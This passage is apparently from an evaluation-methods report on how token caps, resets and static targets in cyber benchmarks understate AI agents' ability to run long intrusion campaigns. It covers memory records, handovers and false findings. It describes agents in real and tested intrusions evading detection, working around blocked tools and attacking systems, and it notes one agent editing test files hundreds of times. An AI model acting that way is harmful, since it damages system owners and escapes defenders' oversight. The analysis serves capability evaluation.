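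Defects in the benchmark caused some failures. Buchanan and colleagues had found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in the previous version. On five tasks, success rates rose from 15% or less to over 50% after repairs, mainly to automatic checks that had rejected valid solutions. A larger budget would not have fixed these defects. The extra time also removed a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4. Someone comparing them under the original limit could easily have mistaken a slow scaffold for a less capable one.

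Larger budgets can also keep helping, but with diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings to compare solutions that agents produced with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Agents kept improving over the whole range, but after a certain point, additional tokens helped no more than they would have if spent on fresh, independent attempts.

*Infrathon* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that AI systems run on. The median run reached 90% of its final score after 11.5% to 40.8% of its time budget, depending on the type of task, with whole systems taking longest. But the last tenth of the score can matter more in an intrusion than in speeding up software. An agent that completes 29 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones scores over 90% and still doesn't reach the final objective.

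A plateau is also evidence about only one generation of models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, finds that performance levelled off in every release period, but at a larger budget each time. This is compatible with AISI's results. A model from 2025 may gain nothing from its fiftieth million tokens, while its successor is still making progress at that point.

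Larger budgets seem to help defensive work less than they help attacks. Kassianik and colleagues also tested agents on investigating a past attack by searching security logs and answering questions. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, even though stronger models had scored above 90%, so there was plenty of room to improve. Choosing the right searches did help. An investigator has nothing like a flag to confirm that a line of inquiry is correct, which fits AISI's view about where extra tokens help.

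AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Chance may explain part of this. If two models each have an 80% chance of solving a task and an evaluator runs each five times, the newer model will have fewer successes about a third of the time. Still, an evaluator who drops a task because an old model always solved it could miss a real decline.

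### Choosing a budget

AISI wants evaluators to publish capability curves instead of single scores. It also reports reach and reliability at each budget, so readers can distinguish a weak model from a strong one that ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators should compare model generations over the same range of budgets and state their rules on submissions and feedback.

Researchers usually run an agent once with a large budget and use that run to estimate what it would have scored with less, as McFadyen and colleagues and Kassianik and colleagues did. METR notes that this works only if the agent would behave the same way with a smaller budget, and recommends telling agents their budget. Kassianik and colleagues did not tell their agents the budget, so their estimates may understate what an agent could do if it had planned for a small one.

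AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks with 5 million tokens, 46 with 20 million, and 49 with either 50 million or 100 million. The minimum informative budget would be about 50 million tokens, but the evaluator would have to pay for runs of 100 million to find that out. A newer model might need more, so evaluators would have to repeat the exercise for each release. A model's reach could also plateau because the suite has no harder tasks left, as the near-perfect scores on AISI's longest CTF tasks suggest.

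Shorter runs might reduce the cost. The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues analysed runs each of 107 tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or nearly 27 billion in all. They found that a statistical model based on 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of AI models. Predicting which new tasks a new AI model would solve was much harder, and they conclude that evaluators will still need longer runs for that.

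## Is carrying records between sessions as good as one longer run?

A larger budget lets a single run go on longer, but many of the intruders of 2026 spread their work over dozens of sessions, each of which could use what earlier ones had saved. In principle, an agent that resumes from accurate records is as likely to finish as one that never stops, and far more likely than one that keeps starting over. But records omit things, and a mistake in them can mislead every later session.

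| How the agent spends its effort | What later work can use | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | The full history and any access gained | Accurate recall, as the window fills |
| One long run with compaction | A summary and any access gained | Whatever the summary omits |
| Separate sessions with saved records | Files and any access gained | Anything the agent didn't write down |
| Independent attempts with resets | Nothing | All progress, along with all mistakes |

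### A task with ten stages

Suppose that a task has ten stages, that an agent succeeds at each with probability 0.7, and that a session ends at its first failure. A session that starts from the beginning finishes with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%. With resets, the chance that at least one of ten sessions finishes is

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰ ≈ 25%.

Now suppose that each session resumes at the stage where the last one failed. Ten sessions leave room for nine failures, because a tenth would end the last session. The agent therefore finishes if at least ten of its first 19 attempts at a stage succeed. The chance of this is the sum of

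C(19, s) × 0.7ˢ × 0.3¹⁹⁻ˢ

for s from 10 to 19, where C(19, s) is the number of ways to choose s attempts out of 19. It comes to about 97%. One long run that could retry failed stages, up to 19 attempts in total, would have exactly the same chance.

Resuming also saves work. The agent needs 1/0.7 attempts per stage on average, or about 14 for the whole task. If it started over after every failure, it would need about 115, most of them spent repeating the early stages.

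Separate sessions can use fewer tokens than one long run. In the earlier example, where each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 200-turn run without compaction uses 40.2 million tokens. Ten sessions of 20 turns use 4.2 million, plus 1 million if the model also rereads 5,000 tokens of notes at every turn. Cost falls by a smaller proportion, because providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

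### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that attempts are independent, so a stage that has just failed still has a 70% chance of working next time. If the agent could instead always do 70% of stages and never do the other 30%, one session would still finish 2.8% of the tasks, but ten sessions would finish no more, with or without records, because the agent would get stuck at the same impossible stage every time. An evaluator who ran each task once would see the same score in both cases and couldn't tell whether more sessions would help.

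Real agents fall in between. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) tested agents on 20 resettable, deliberately vulnerable programs. A single agent found the flaw and proved it in 50.8% of runs. Teams of three agents that didn't communicate succeeded in 64.2%, at about 2.5 times the cost per proven flaw. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the teams would have reached 88%. They presumably fell short because some targets were too hard for all three agents.

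The example also assumes accurate records. If one handover in ten introduces an error that no later session can recover from, the chance of finishing within ten sessions falls from 97% to about 65%. Resuming would still beat starting over unless more than about 35% of handovers introduced such an error.

Finally, the target has to stay the same. If its owner has a 10% chance of shutting the intruder out for good at each break, the chance of finishing is again about 65%. Smaller changes do less harm, since a new password might force the agent to repeat one stage instead of ten. The agent's own failures can also change the target. For example, repeated wrong passwords may lock an account, which lowers the next attempt's chance of success below 70%. One continuous run faces the same risks if it lasts as many days, because the owner has just as long to notice it.

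### One deep run or ten shallow ones

McFadyen and colleagues used their runs on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity to compare giving one run a fixed number of tokens with splitting the same number equally among ten independent runs. The ten runs together counted as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Gain from splitting | Total budget at which splitting starts to help (tokens) |
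|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 points | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 points | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 points | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 points | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 points | 23–30 million |

Splitting helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers questions. A medical answer takes few tokens and doesn't build on earlier work, so each of ten tries is useful. On the other three benchmarks, the agent works in an environment that keeps its changes. It writes files, runs tests and builds on the results, and each independent run has to repeat that work.

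On all five benchmarks, newer models also gained less from splitting the budget across runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one. The comparison didn't include CTFs or cyber ranges, but they have the same kind of environment as the three benchmarks where splitting helped least, so one deep run is probably the better use of a limited budget there too.

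Jorgensen and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the number of tokens needed for a given task varies between runs. Suppose a run of 10 million tokens solves a task half the time. If one run in six could solve it with 1 million tokens, at least one of ten such runs would succeed 84% of the time, and splitting the tokens across short runs would be better. If only one run in a thousand could, at least one of ten would succeed 1% of the time. Agents' tasks are closer to the second case.

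An agent can benefit from its own earlier work even when nothing in the environment carries over. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that checking and revising one solution beat generating separate solutions at every token budget, and that combining the two methods worked best. Generating separate solutions took less clock time than revising one, however, because the model could write them all at once.

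### What if nobody can reset the target?

Independent attempts require a target that can return to its original condition. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment as stateful if an attacker can't undo the effects of earlier attempts. A login page that locks accounts is stateful in this sense, but a program that the attacker has copied to their own computer is not, because they can make a fresh copy at any time. McFadyen and colleagues use the word more broadly, so a CTF they call stateful can still be resettable.

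For targets that can be reset, Wei and colleagues compared plain repetition with a method in which the model read its last failed attempt and wrote better instructions for the next. Only the records carried over, since the target started afresh each time. This method solved more tasks than plain repetition did with the same number of attempts. The test used 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students, and the agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. An attacker could raise that to at least 81% with less than $36 of computing.

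For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues assumed that an intruder gets only one chance. They used the agent's single-attempt score on the same CTF tasks and did not test the assumption on a live target. The assumption suits a target that locks everyone out after one failure. It fits Operation Snowball badly, because that agent worked around several obstacles over two weeks and kept the access it had gained. A single-attempt score leaves out how one attempt affects the next, such as when a locked account makes it harder or a newly created account makes it easier.

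Their model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, is now far behind. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on practice machines that an attacker takes over step by step. Kimi K2.5, also open-weight, completed about half the steps on the two harder machines, and Claude Opus 4.8, in a newer scaffold, completed them all. Qwen often got stuck repeating one command, so fresh attempts and new instructions were especially valuable for it. Newer models may gain less from them.

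### Long histories and handovers

Many experiments on memory use everyday tasks. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 20 tasks on a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 software repairs, without clearing the conversation or the agent's files between tasks. It compared the results with separate runs of the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well either way, but DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average without the resets.

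Consistency fell more than average scores did. GPT-5.4's average on software repairs barely changed, but the share of repairs it got right on all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. All three models also wrote 20–60% fewer output tokens per task. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could safely skip code they already knew, but DeepSeek rushed into broad changes and edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in separate runs.

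In the same experiments, agents did worse when they kept their full history. With a 200,000-token window and compaction, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within a point of their separate runs on software repairs. With a 1-million-token window, agents carried up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, and GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek lost 15.1. Compacting too often also hurt performance. A window of only 32,000 tokens cut accuracy on the smartphone tasks by 2–12 points, even in separate runs.

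These tasks didn't depend on one another, so an agent that forgot everything could still do the next one. In an intrusion, later stages need what earlier ones found, so forgetting would do much more harm. Training can reduce some of the harm. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model on sequences of smartphone tasks, and it then lost 6.0 points when it did software repairs in sequence, compared with 21.9 points for the same model trained on single tasks.

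A session that starts from a handover file has less information than one that keeps its full history. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had six models take over 739 synthetic tasks that another model had begun. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of tasks when it saw only the end of the earlier transcript, 52.1% when it saw a structured record of the same length, and 57.9% when it saw the full history.

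All six models scored higher with the full history than with the record, by 1.9 to 11 points. An older model, GPT-4.1, wrote the records, so better records might close part of the gap. The full history helped these models but hindered Froger and colleagues' agents, most likely because the models' histories were much shorter than 900,000 tokens.

### Does better memory help security agents?

Several 2026 papers on penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, report that agents do better when they keep records. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), adding memory to an agent running on GPT-5.2 raised its score on one set of tasks from 77 to 85. With memory, the agent also took over four machines in a practice network instead of three, because it still had the credentials the fourth required. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) reports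 that its agents, which reuse experience from earlier tasks, did substantially worse without long-term memory, especially on CyberGym.

*Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) reports the largest difference. A system with structured records solved 88.2% of CTF tasks, while its best rival solved 44.1%. The comparison is between whole systems, so the records may account for only part of the gap.

Lovelace and colleagues found no benefit from giving their Opus 4.8 agents notes on what they had already examined. The agents took over all three practice machines in every run, with or without the notes. But the tasks were too short to test memory properly. The agents never repeated a search, so they hadn't forgotten anything that the notes could restore. Maintaining notes also made the older system with Kimi K2.5 spend 2.9 times as long reasoning in each cycle.

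Three further runs on a longer target come closest to a campaign. Each call to the model, Claude Opus 5, began with an empty context and worked from a database of earlier findings. When a run reached the provider's usage limit, the researchers paused it and later resumed from the database. The records stayed intact, and the agents never repeated a completed task, but none of the runs gained control of the machine within 60 decisions. The agents kept splitting their work on the same two services into ever smaller checks, and the final records of two runs contain no attempt to break in. This resembles the version of the ten-stage example with an impossible stage, which an agent cannot pass however often it resumes.

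### How a false record survives

When an agent saves a false finding, such as the credentials Claude invented in 2025, and nobody catches it, later sessions often have only the record, not the evidence behind it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that an agent working through a memory system sees only what the system stored and then retrieved for the current question. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that trust their memory without checking it.

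An agent can record a guess as a fact when it writes notes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested personal assistants and found that they had recorded as confirmed 86–100% of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted. An agent in an intrusion could similarly record "this server may hold the backups" as "this server holds the backups".

Rewriting the record doesn't reliably remove errors. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how false claims survive when a model repeatedly rewrites its own summary, as it does in compaction. For *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted errors in an assistant's memory, and 80% of the altered values remained at the end of the conversation. These errors raised the failure rate by 43 points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The increase was 68 points when the assistant had no other evidence and 10 points when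 it had some.

An agent may follow a false record even when its own reasoning contradicts it. In one example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. The agent recognised that the answer to a sum was 61, then doubled it and gave 122.

Errors also persist in the tools that agents write. One of Froger and colleagues' agents wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and kept using it in later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts limited to a fixed number of items like this one, and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

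*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a further step, in which an agent draws a faulty rule from past work, acts on it, and then draws the same rule again from the results. For example, an agent might decide that a company's servers never accept remote logins and stop trying them. Its logs would then contain no successful remote logins, which would seem to confirm the rule.

False dead ends like this are probably the most damaging errors in a long intrusion. A wrong password fails as soon as the agent tries it, but if the agent records a server as empty because a connection timed out, later sessions have no reason to check it again. An agent could easily make this kind of error. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6 kept ten well-organised files while playing Pokémon, including one of lessons from its own failures. In one entry, it recorded that a wall is solid along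 a whole row. That saves hours of searching if it is correct, but the agent may never find the way through if it is wrong.

Independent attempts don't carry false findings forward, because each reset deletes them along with the true ones. A less drastic remedy is to repair the memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that this stopped errors from spreading more effectively than correcting the later conversation, and that doing both nearly eliminated the errors. *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes keeping the raw records of past work and discarding the rules after each use. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that it is easier to make a separate checking agent sceptical than to make an agent criticise itself.

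The newer scaffold that Lovelace and colleagues used is stricter because it saves an observation only if the text was copied exactly from a tool's real output. This would keep an invented password out of the records, but the agent could still misread real output, as the agents in the July government breach did at first.

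## Which long-running capabilities do capped episodes not observe?

A long campaign requires at least ten abilities that capped episodes measure poorly or not at all. Evaluators could observe two of them by raising the budget. Four others depend on state that persists between sessions, and a larger budget would only partly reveal them. The remaining four require either a target that changes over days or more than one target, so no budget will reveal them in an environment that has neither.

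The table sorts the ten capabilities by the restriction an evaluator would have to lift first. Some, such as reusing a finding on another target, require lifting more than one. The evidence column shows how well the incidents and tests establish that agents themselves have each capability, which is harder to show than the success of a campaign that involved agents.

| Capability | Hidden by | Most relevant case | Evidence that agents have it | Would a larger budget alone reveal it? |
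|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a large network before any result appears | Cap | Hugging Face incident | Good | Yes |
| Recovering from a long unproductive line of work | Cap | Operation Snowball | Weak | Yes |
| Resuming from records | Reset | Operation Snowball | Good | Partly |
| Using a finding days later or on another target | Reset | Government breach | Moderate on one target, weak across targets | Only on one target |
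| Handing work to another agent or person | Reset | 2025 espionage campaign | Moderate | Only between agents |
| Correcting one's own false records | Reset | Government breach | Moderate for recent errors | Partly |
| Waiting for events in calendar time | Static target | None known | None | No |
| Coping with changed credentials and patched systems | Static target | None known | Weak, from tests | No |
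| Responding to defenders over days | Static target | Operation Snowball | Weak | No |
| Dividing effort among targets | Single target | Attacks across Asia | Weak, because operators may decide | No |

### Abilities that a higher cap would reveal

An agent searching a large network has to keep going when nearly every machine is useless and there is no sign that it is getting closer. If a cap ends the run before the first useful find, the agent may score no better than one that had no idea what to do. The July incident at the AI company Hugging Face involved far more activity than most tests allow. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions over four and a half days, while Irregular's larger budgets allow 1,000 turns. Actions and turns aren't quite the same, but the difference is large. The count is good evidence because it comes from the agent's own logs, but it doesn't show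 how long the agent searched before finding anything. A test by OpenAI comes closer to measuring that. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on one product. A two-hour limit would have stopped it 7% of the way through, so a generous time limit was enough to reveal the ability in this case.

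Agents recover from small failures, such as a mistyped command, in almost every test. It is harder to abandon an approach after hours of work when nothing has clearly gone wrong. Irregular points out that short tests leave no time for strategic dead ends to develop. A cap can also stop a run in the middle of a dead end, before anyone learns whether the agent would have got out. Mascellino and Paganini report that the agents in Operation Snowball and the government breach changed tactics when blocked. This is weak evidence that agents can leave dead ends, since a blocked attack is an obvious signal to change course and a server that is merely the wrong place to look gives no such signal. Claude Opus 5 got stuck on two such services in tests by Lovelace and colleagues, so some recent models still seem to have trouble with this. A larger budget would show whether an agent escapes a dead end,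 but an evaluator would have to read the transcript to distinguish a late change of plan from slow progress on the original one.

### Abilities that depend on saved state

To resume from records, an agent has to start with an empty context, work out what earlier sessions did, and continue without repeating or skipping anything. Because of the reset, no ordinary episode begins this way. Operation Snowball and the "bandcampro" case are good evidence that agents resume work in campaigns. The agent that attacked Hugging Face also worked across short-lived sandboxes, so it had to continue after losing its working environment. It is less certain how much of this the models did themselves, because software may have chosen which records they saw. A longer episode would show part of this ability, since the agent would have to continue from its own compaction summaries. But those summaries would be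 recent and about a target it hadn't left. In a campaign, notes from a week earlier may no longer be true, and the agent has to decide which of them to trust.

An agent may find something that becomes decisive only a week later. To use it, the agent has to record it without knowing what it will be for, then recognise when it matters. The government breach is moderate evidence for this on one target. It began at a single government portal, according to Tenable, and the agents used accounts taken at one stage to go further at a later one. But the whole operation took only four days, so it doesn't show a delay as long as a week.

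Evidence for reuse on another target is weaker. TrendAI describes a group that broke into six Mexican government agencies in nine days with an AI agent's support. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* covers what appears to be the same campaign, but reports nine agencies by mid-February 2026, all attacked by one person. What the agent learned about one agency's systems may have helped it at the next, but the agencies may also have had the same weaknesses, or the attacker may have remembered what worked. A larger episode budget would show delayed use within one network, but not reuse on another target.

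When an agent hands work over, it has to predict what someone who wasn't there will need to know. Anthropic lists documentation and handoff as the last of six phases in the 2025 espionage campaign, and has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams. This is moderate evidence, because we don't know how well the recipients managed with Claude's files. A handover can also take minutes, as when one instance of Claude gave tasks to others. A long episode can include these short handovers if the scaffold runs several agents, though Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench does not yet cover coordination between models comprehensively. A handover to a person, or to a team that starts work weeks later, would need another participant and a larger budget.

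To correct false records, an agent has to doubt what it wrote. In the government breach, agents rechecked findings, which is moderate evidence that a group of agents can catch recent errors. We don't have a comparable case of an agent finding a mistake that had been in its notes for weeks. Because the reset deletes false records, evaluators don't see whether the agent would have corrected them. A larger budget would reveal some errors that build up within one run, but these errors are hard to measure. Irregular calls its own tools for tracking how errors accumulate over long tasks "coarse-grained".

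### Abilities that need a changing target or several targets

An agent that needs an administrator to log in should recognise that it has to wait, stop using tokens, and come back at the right time. No agent in the campaigns from 2025 and 2026 is known to have chosen to wait. In a static range where no administrator ever logs in, waiting achieves nothing however high the cap is, and an agent will do better by trying other things.

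When credentials expire or owners patch their systems, an agent has to notice that something in its notes no longer works, understand why, and find a replacement. Most ranges do not test this, because a password that works on turn 10 still works on turn 1,000. The published campaigns contain no clear case of an agent coping with such a change over days, but tests on real software offer some weak evidence. After GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour success, investigators found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Socket reports that the model adapted its attack to the release in another 12 hours. This shows that the model could overcome stronger protections, but it does not show whether the model would have noticed the change without help.

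Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, noticed a patch that developers had added to a program's source code 55 minutes before the test began. The model recognised that the patch might fix a security flaw, and it successfully attacked the unpatched version five hours after the patch appeared. Users received the patch four days later. An intruder could have used the flaw during those four days, but would then have needed another way into any system whose owner installed the update. The test ended long before the patch reached users, and giving the model more tokens would not have updated the program it was attacking.

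To respond to defenders over several days, an agent must infer from small signs that someone has noticed the intrusion, then change its behaviour and keep to the change. Snowball's agent wrote a replacement for a blocked tool, so agents can get round some automatic defences. Human defenders are harder to read, since they may watch quietly for a while and then close every stolen account at once. Even short tests give some reason to doubt that agents can handle this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 52% success rate at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra did much better on other tests. Irregular's scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the agent within one episode. To observe how agents handle slower responses, an evaluator would have to add a defender who reads each day's logs and acts on them the next day.

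Dividing effort among targets means deciding when to drop each one and when to return to it. Suppose an attacker with 100 million tokens chooses among ten companies. Two take 5 million tokens each to break into and the other eight take 200 million each, but the attacker can't tell which are which. An agent that spends up to 10 million tokens on each company gets into both weak ones, using 90 million in total. An agent that stays with its first choice until it gets in has an 80% chance of running out of tokens before it breaks into any. If an evaluator tested both agents on one company at a time with the same token cap, they would score the same, however large the cap.

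VULONE's operator in Asia and the operator Acronis describes divided their effort among many targets, but it is unclear how much of this their agents decided. The agent in Unit 42's July case chose its own targets, but without success.

### Are these only short skills in sequence?

A sceptic could reply that none of these is a separate ability. A two-week campaign consists of thousands of small decisions, many of them like the ones in a CTF. On this view, scores on short tasks already contain the information that matters, and a long operation only requires the agent to use the same skills more often. In the simplest version, the agent has one try at each of n steps, and the steps are independent. If it succeeds at them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of completing the operation is

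P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The rival view would gain strong support if an evaluator could use several models' scores on the parts to predict how often each would complete the joined task before running it, and if those predictions were as accurate for long sequences as for short ones. It would be evidence against the view if models with the same scores on the parts had very different completion rates on the joined task.

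The most relevant results come from Irregular, whose CyScenarioBench organises each scenario as an attack tree, a diagram of an attacker's possible steps and what each one requires. Irregular found that models often did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put them in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. Some models act on details of the network they have made up, such as access they don't have. In late 2025, Irregular described a similar divide between tactics and strategy. Models usually wrote correct commands but struggled to work out what to test next when they were blocked.

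GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, is the clearest example. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it succeeded at about 80% of short tasks in two of three areas but solved no scenarios, a difference Irregular calls a "composition gap". The Chinese model GLM-5.2 also solved no scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it often completed reconnaissance or an early attack, then failed to carry that progress through the remaining steps.

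A model that passes individual tasks but fails the full sequence is less dangerous than its single-task scores suggest. These failures therefore don't support Irregular's conclusion that single-task tests underestimate the risk by concealing them. The tests would underestimate the risk only if they also missed abilities that help a model in a longer operation.

### Do scores on the parts predict the whole?

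Irregular's figures allow a rough test of the rival view. Suppose that a typical scenario requires three network attacks, three steps of finding and exploiting software flaws, and one step of evading detection. If a model's success rates in these areas are a, v and e, it should complete

a³ × v³ × e

of its attempts. This mix of steps is hypothetical, and was chosen here because it roughly reproduces one of the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other rows are therefore the real test. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Irregular published slightly different figures for it in two reports.

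| Model and report | Network attacks | Software flaws | Evasion | Predicted scenario success | Actual scenario success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, its own report | 98% | 91% | 56% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra report | 94% | 85% | 51% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% | 59% |

The prediction for Astra is fairly close. Its scenario success was more than twice Sol's even though its evasion score hardly changed, but small improvements on the parts can produce a difference that large when they multiply over several steps. The same formula overestimates both GPT-5.2-Codex and Sol's earlier result by 12 points, as we would expect if those two models had trouble with sequences of steps.

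Chance could explain the zero, depending on how many attempts Irregular made. If GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate were 12%, the probability of it failing every attempt would be about 28% with ten attempts and less than 0.2% with 50. Irregular also cautioned that a different scaffold might change the result, and its task sets may have changed between reports. The figures are therefore compatible with a moderate version of the rival view but don't confirm it.

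The short tasks are also becoming too easy to separate the best models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had already solved every short task at least once. Astra later solved 20 of 22, two fewer than Sol in its own report, yet did far better on the scenarios. Ranking the two by the number of short tasks solved would have wrongly put Sol ahead. Success rates over repeated attempts are more informative, but they also stop separating models as scores approach 100%.

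AISI's results show that multiplying scores can also greatly underestimate a model. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and finished the 32-step range The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. If an agent had one try at each step and a 71.4% chance of passing it, it would finish about once in 50,000 attempts. Matching the observed 20% would require about 95% per step. Most steps in the range are presumably easier than AISI's expert tasks, and the agent can retry those that fail. With two independent tries per step at 71.4%, the predicted completion rate rises to about 7%, and with three it is 47%. Predictions from short-task scores therefore need to include how often the agent can recover and try again, one of the abilities that a tight cap hides.

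GLM-5.2 is a weak counterexample. Irregular found its technical depth on short tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which did better on the scenarios. But GLM-5.2 was less reliable, and differences in reliability compound over a sequence of steps. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes a ten-step sequence 60% of the time, while one that succeeds at 85% completes it only 20% of the time, even though both could demonstrate every technique at least once. To show that GLM-5.2 lacked a separate ability to sustain long work, Irregular would have to compare it with a model that was equally reliable on the individual steps.

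Irregular's own scale of difficulty is closer to the rival view than its phrase "composition gap" suggests. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* scores each step of a scenario and combines the scores as

D = o/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)),

where s₁ to sₙ are the difficulties of the n steps and o is a score from 0 to 10 for planning and coordinating the operation as a whole. The exponentials give the hardest steps most of the weight, and coordination can add at most two points.

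In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step operation based on the Russian espionage group APT29, the hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole scenario scores 5.4. Coordination scores 4.2, which adds only 0.84 points to the total, so the steps themselves account for about 4.6. Coordination can add at most two points, but that is still a large increase because it multiplies the underlying difficulty by e², or about 7.4. Irregular calls the two-point limit its current best estimate, and the scale describes difficulty for people, who may find coordination easier than models do.

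An older experiment gives the rival view some direct support. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 could attack a simulated network when a toolkit called Incalmo handled the technical details. Without the toolkit, the model misdiagnosed the situation and gave up. This suggests the model could manage a sequence once each step was easy enough. But Incalmo replaces many commands with one, which leaves fewer decisions to make, so it probably made the sequence shorter as well as easier. Sonnet 4.5 could later attack some networks without the toolkit.

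These comparisons all concern work within a single episode, so they apply mainly to the two abilities hidden by the cap. For those two, the rival view may well become more accurate as models grow more reliable. For most of the other eight, evaluators have not measured the relevant short skills in a cyber setting. Resuming from records is a partial exception, because Li and colleagues scored models on taking over half-finished tasks, but those tasks were synthetic and did not involve intrusions. Waiting may require only two short decisions, one to stop and one to check again later, but a CTF on an unchanging target gives an agent no reason to make either. Even if long operations consist entirely of short skills, today's scores could still leave out several that matter.

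## Do test conditions also make agents look stronger than they are?

Caps and resets make agents look weaker than they would be in a long campaign. Other test conditions favour the agent, and one evaluation can have both problems. For example, AISI acknowledges that its low token cap understates what models can do and that its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems.

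### How a test helps the agent

Most test targets are designed to be breakable. AISI explains that experts build its ranges by linking weaknesses into a chain that begins inside the network. An agent has good reason to keep trying in these ranges because a way through exists. A real network may have no weakness the agent can use, as in Unit 42's July case, where both targets happened to have safe settings.

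This objection is somewhat weaker now that AISI has built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

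AISI has also tested agents on a copy of the cloud platform its own researchers use, which wasn't designed as a test. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step route that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. However, the agent started with a researcher's access.

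Tests that start an agent inside the network overstate its success for attackers who would have to break in first. Suppose an agent finishes a range in 60% of runs but could break into only one in ten comparable companies from outside. If the two chances are independent, it would succeed against 6% of companies. An attacker who bought access from another group would skip the break-in and succeed against 60%. Criminals often buy access this way, so the starting foothold is realistic for some of them.

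In a CTF, the agent also knows that there is a flag to find. Liu and colleagues measured how much it helps to know more about a target. With only a starting address, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks in company networks and found 16.1% of the website flaws. With hints about the layout and the weak points, these rates rose to 46.3% and 33.0%. Such hints reveal more than a goal does, so the gains probably overstate the value of knowing the goal. But a more specific goal might have kept agents searching in one network, where they took over a company's wiki and then failed to search it properly for the passwords they needed to continue.

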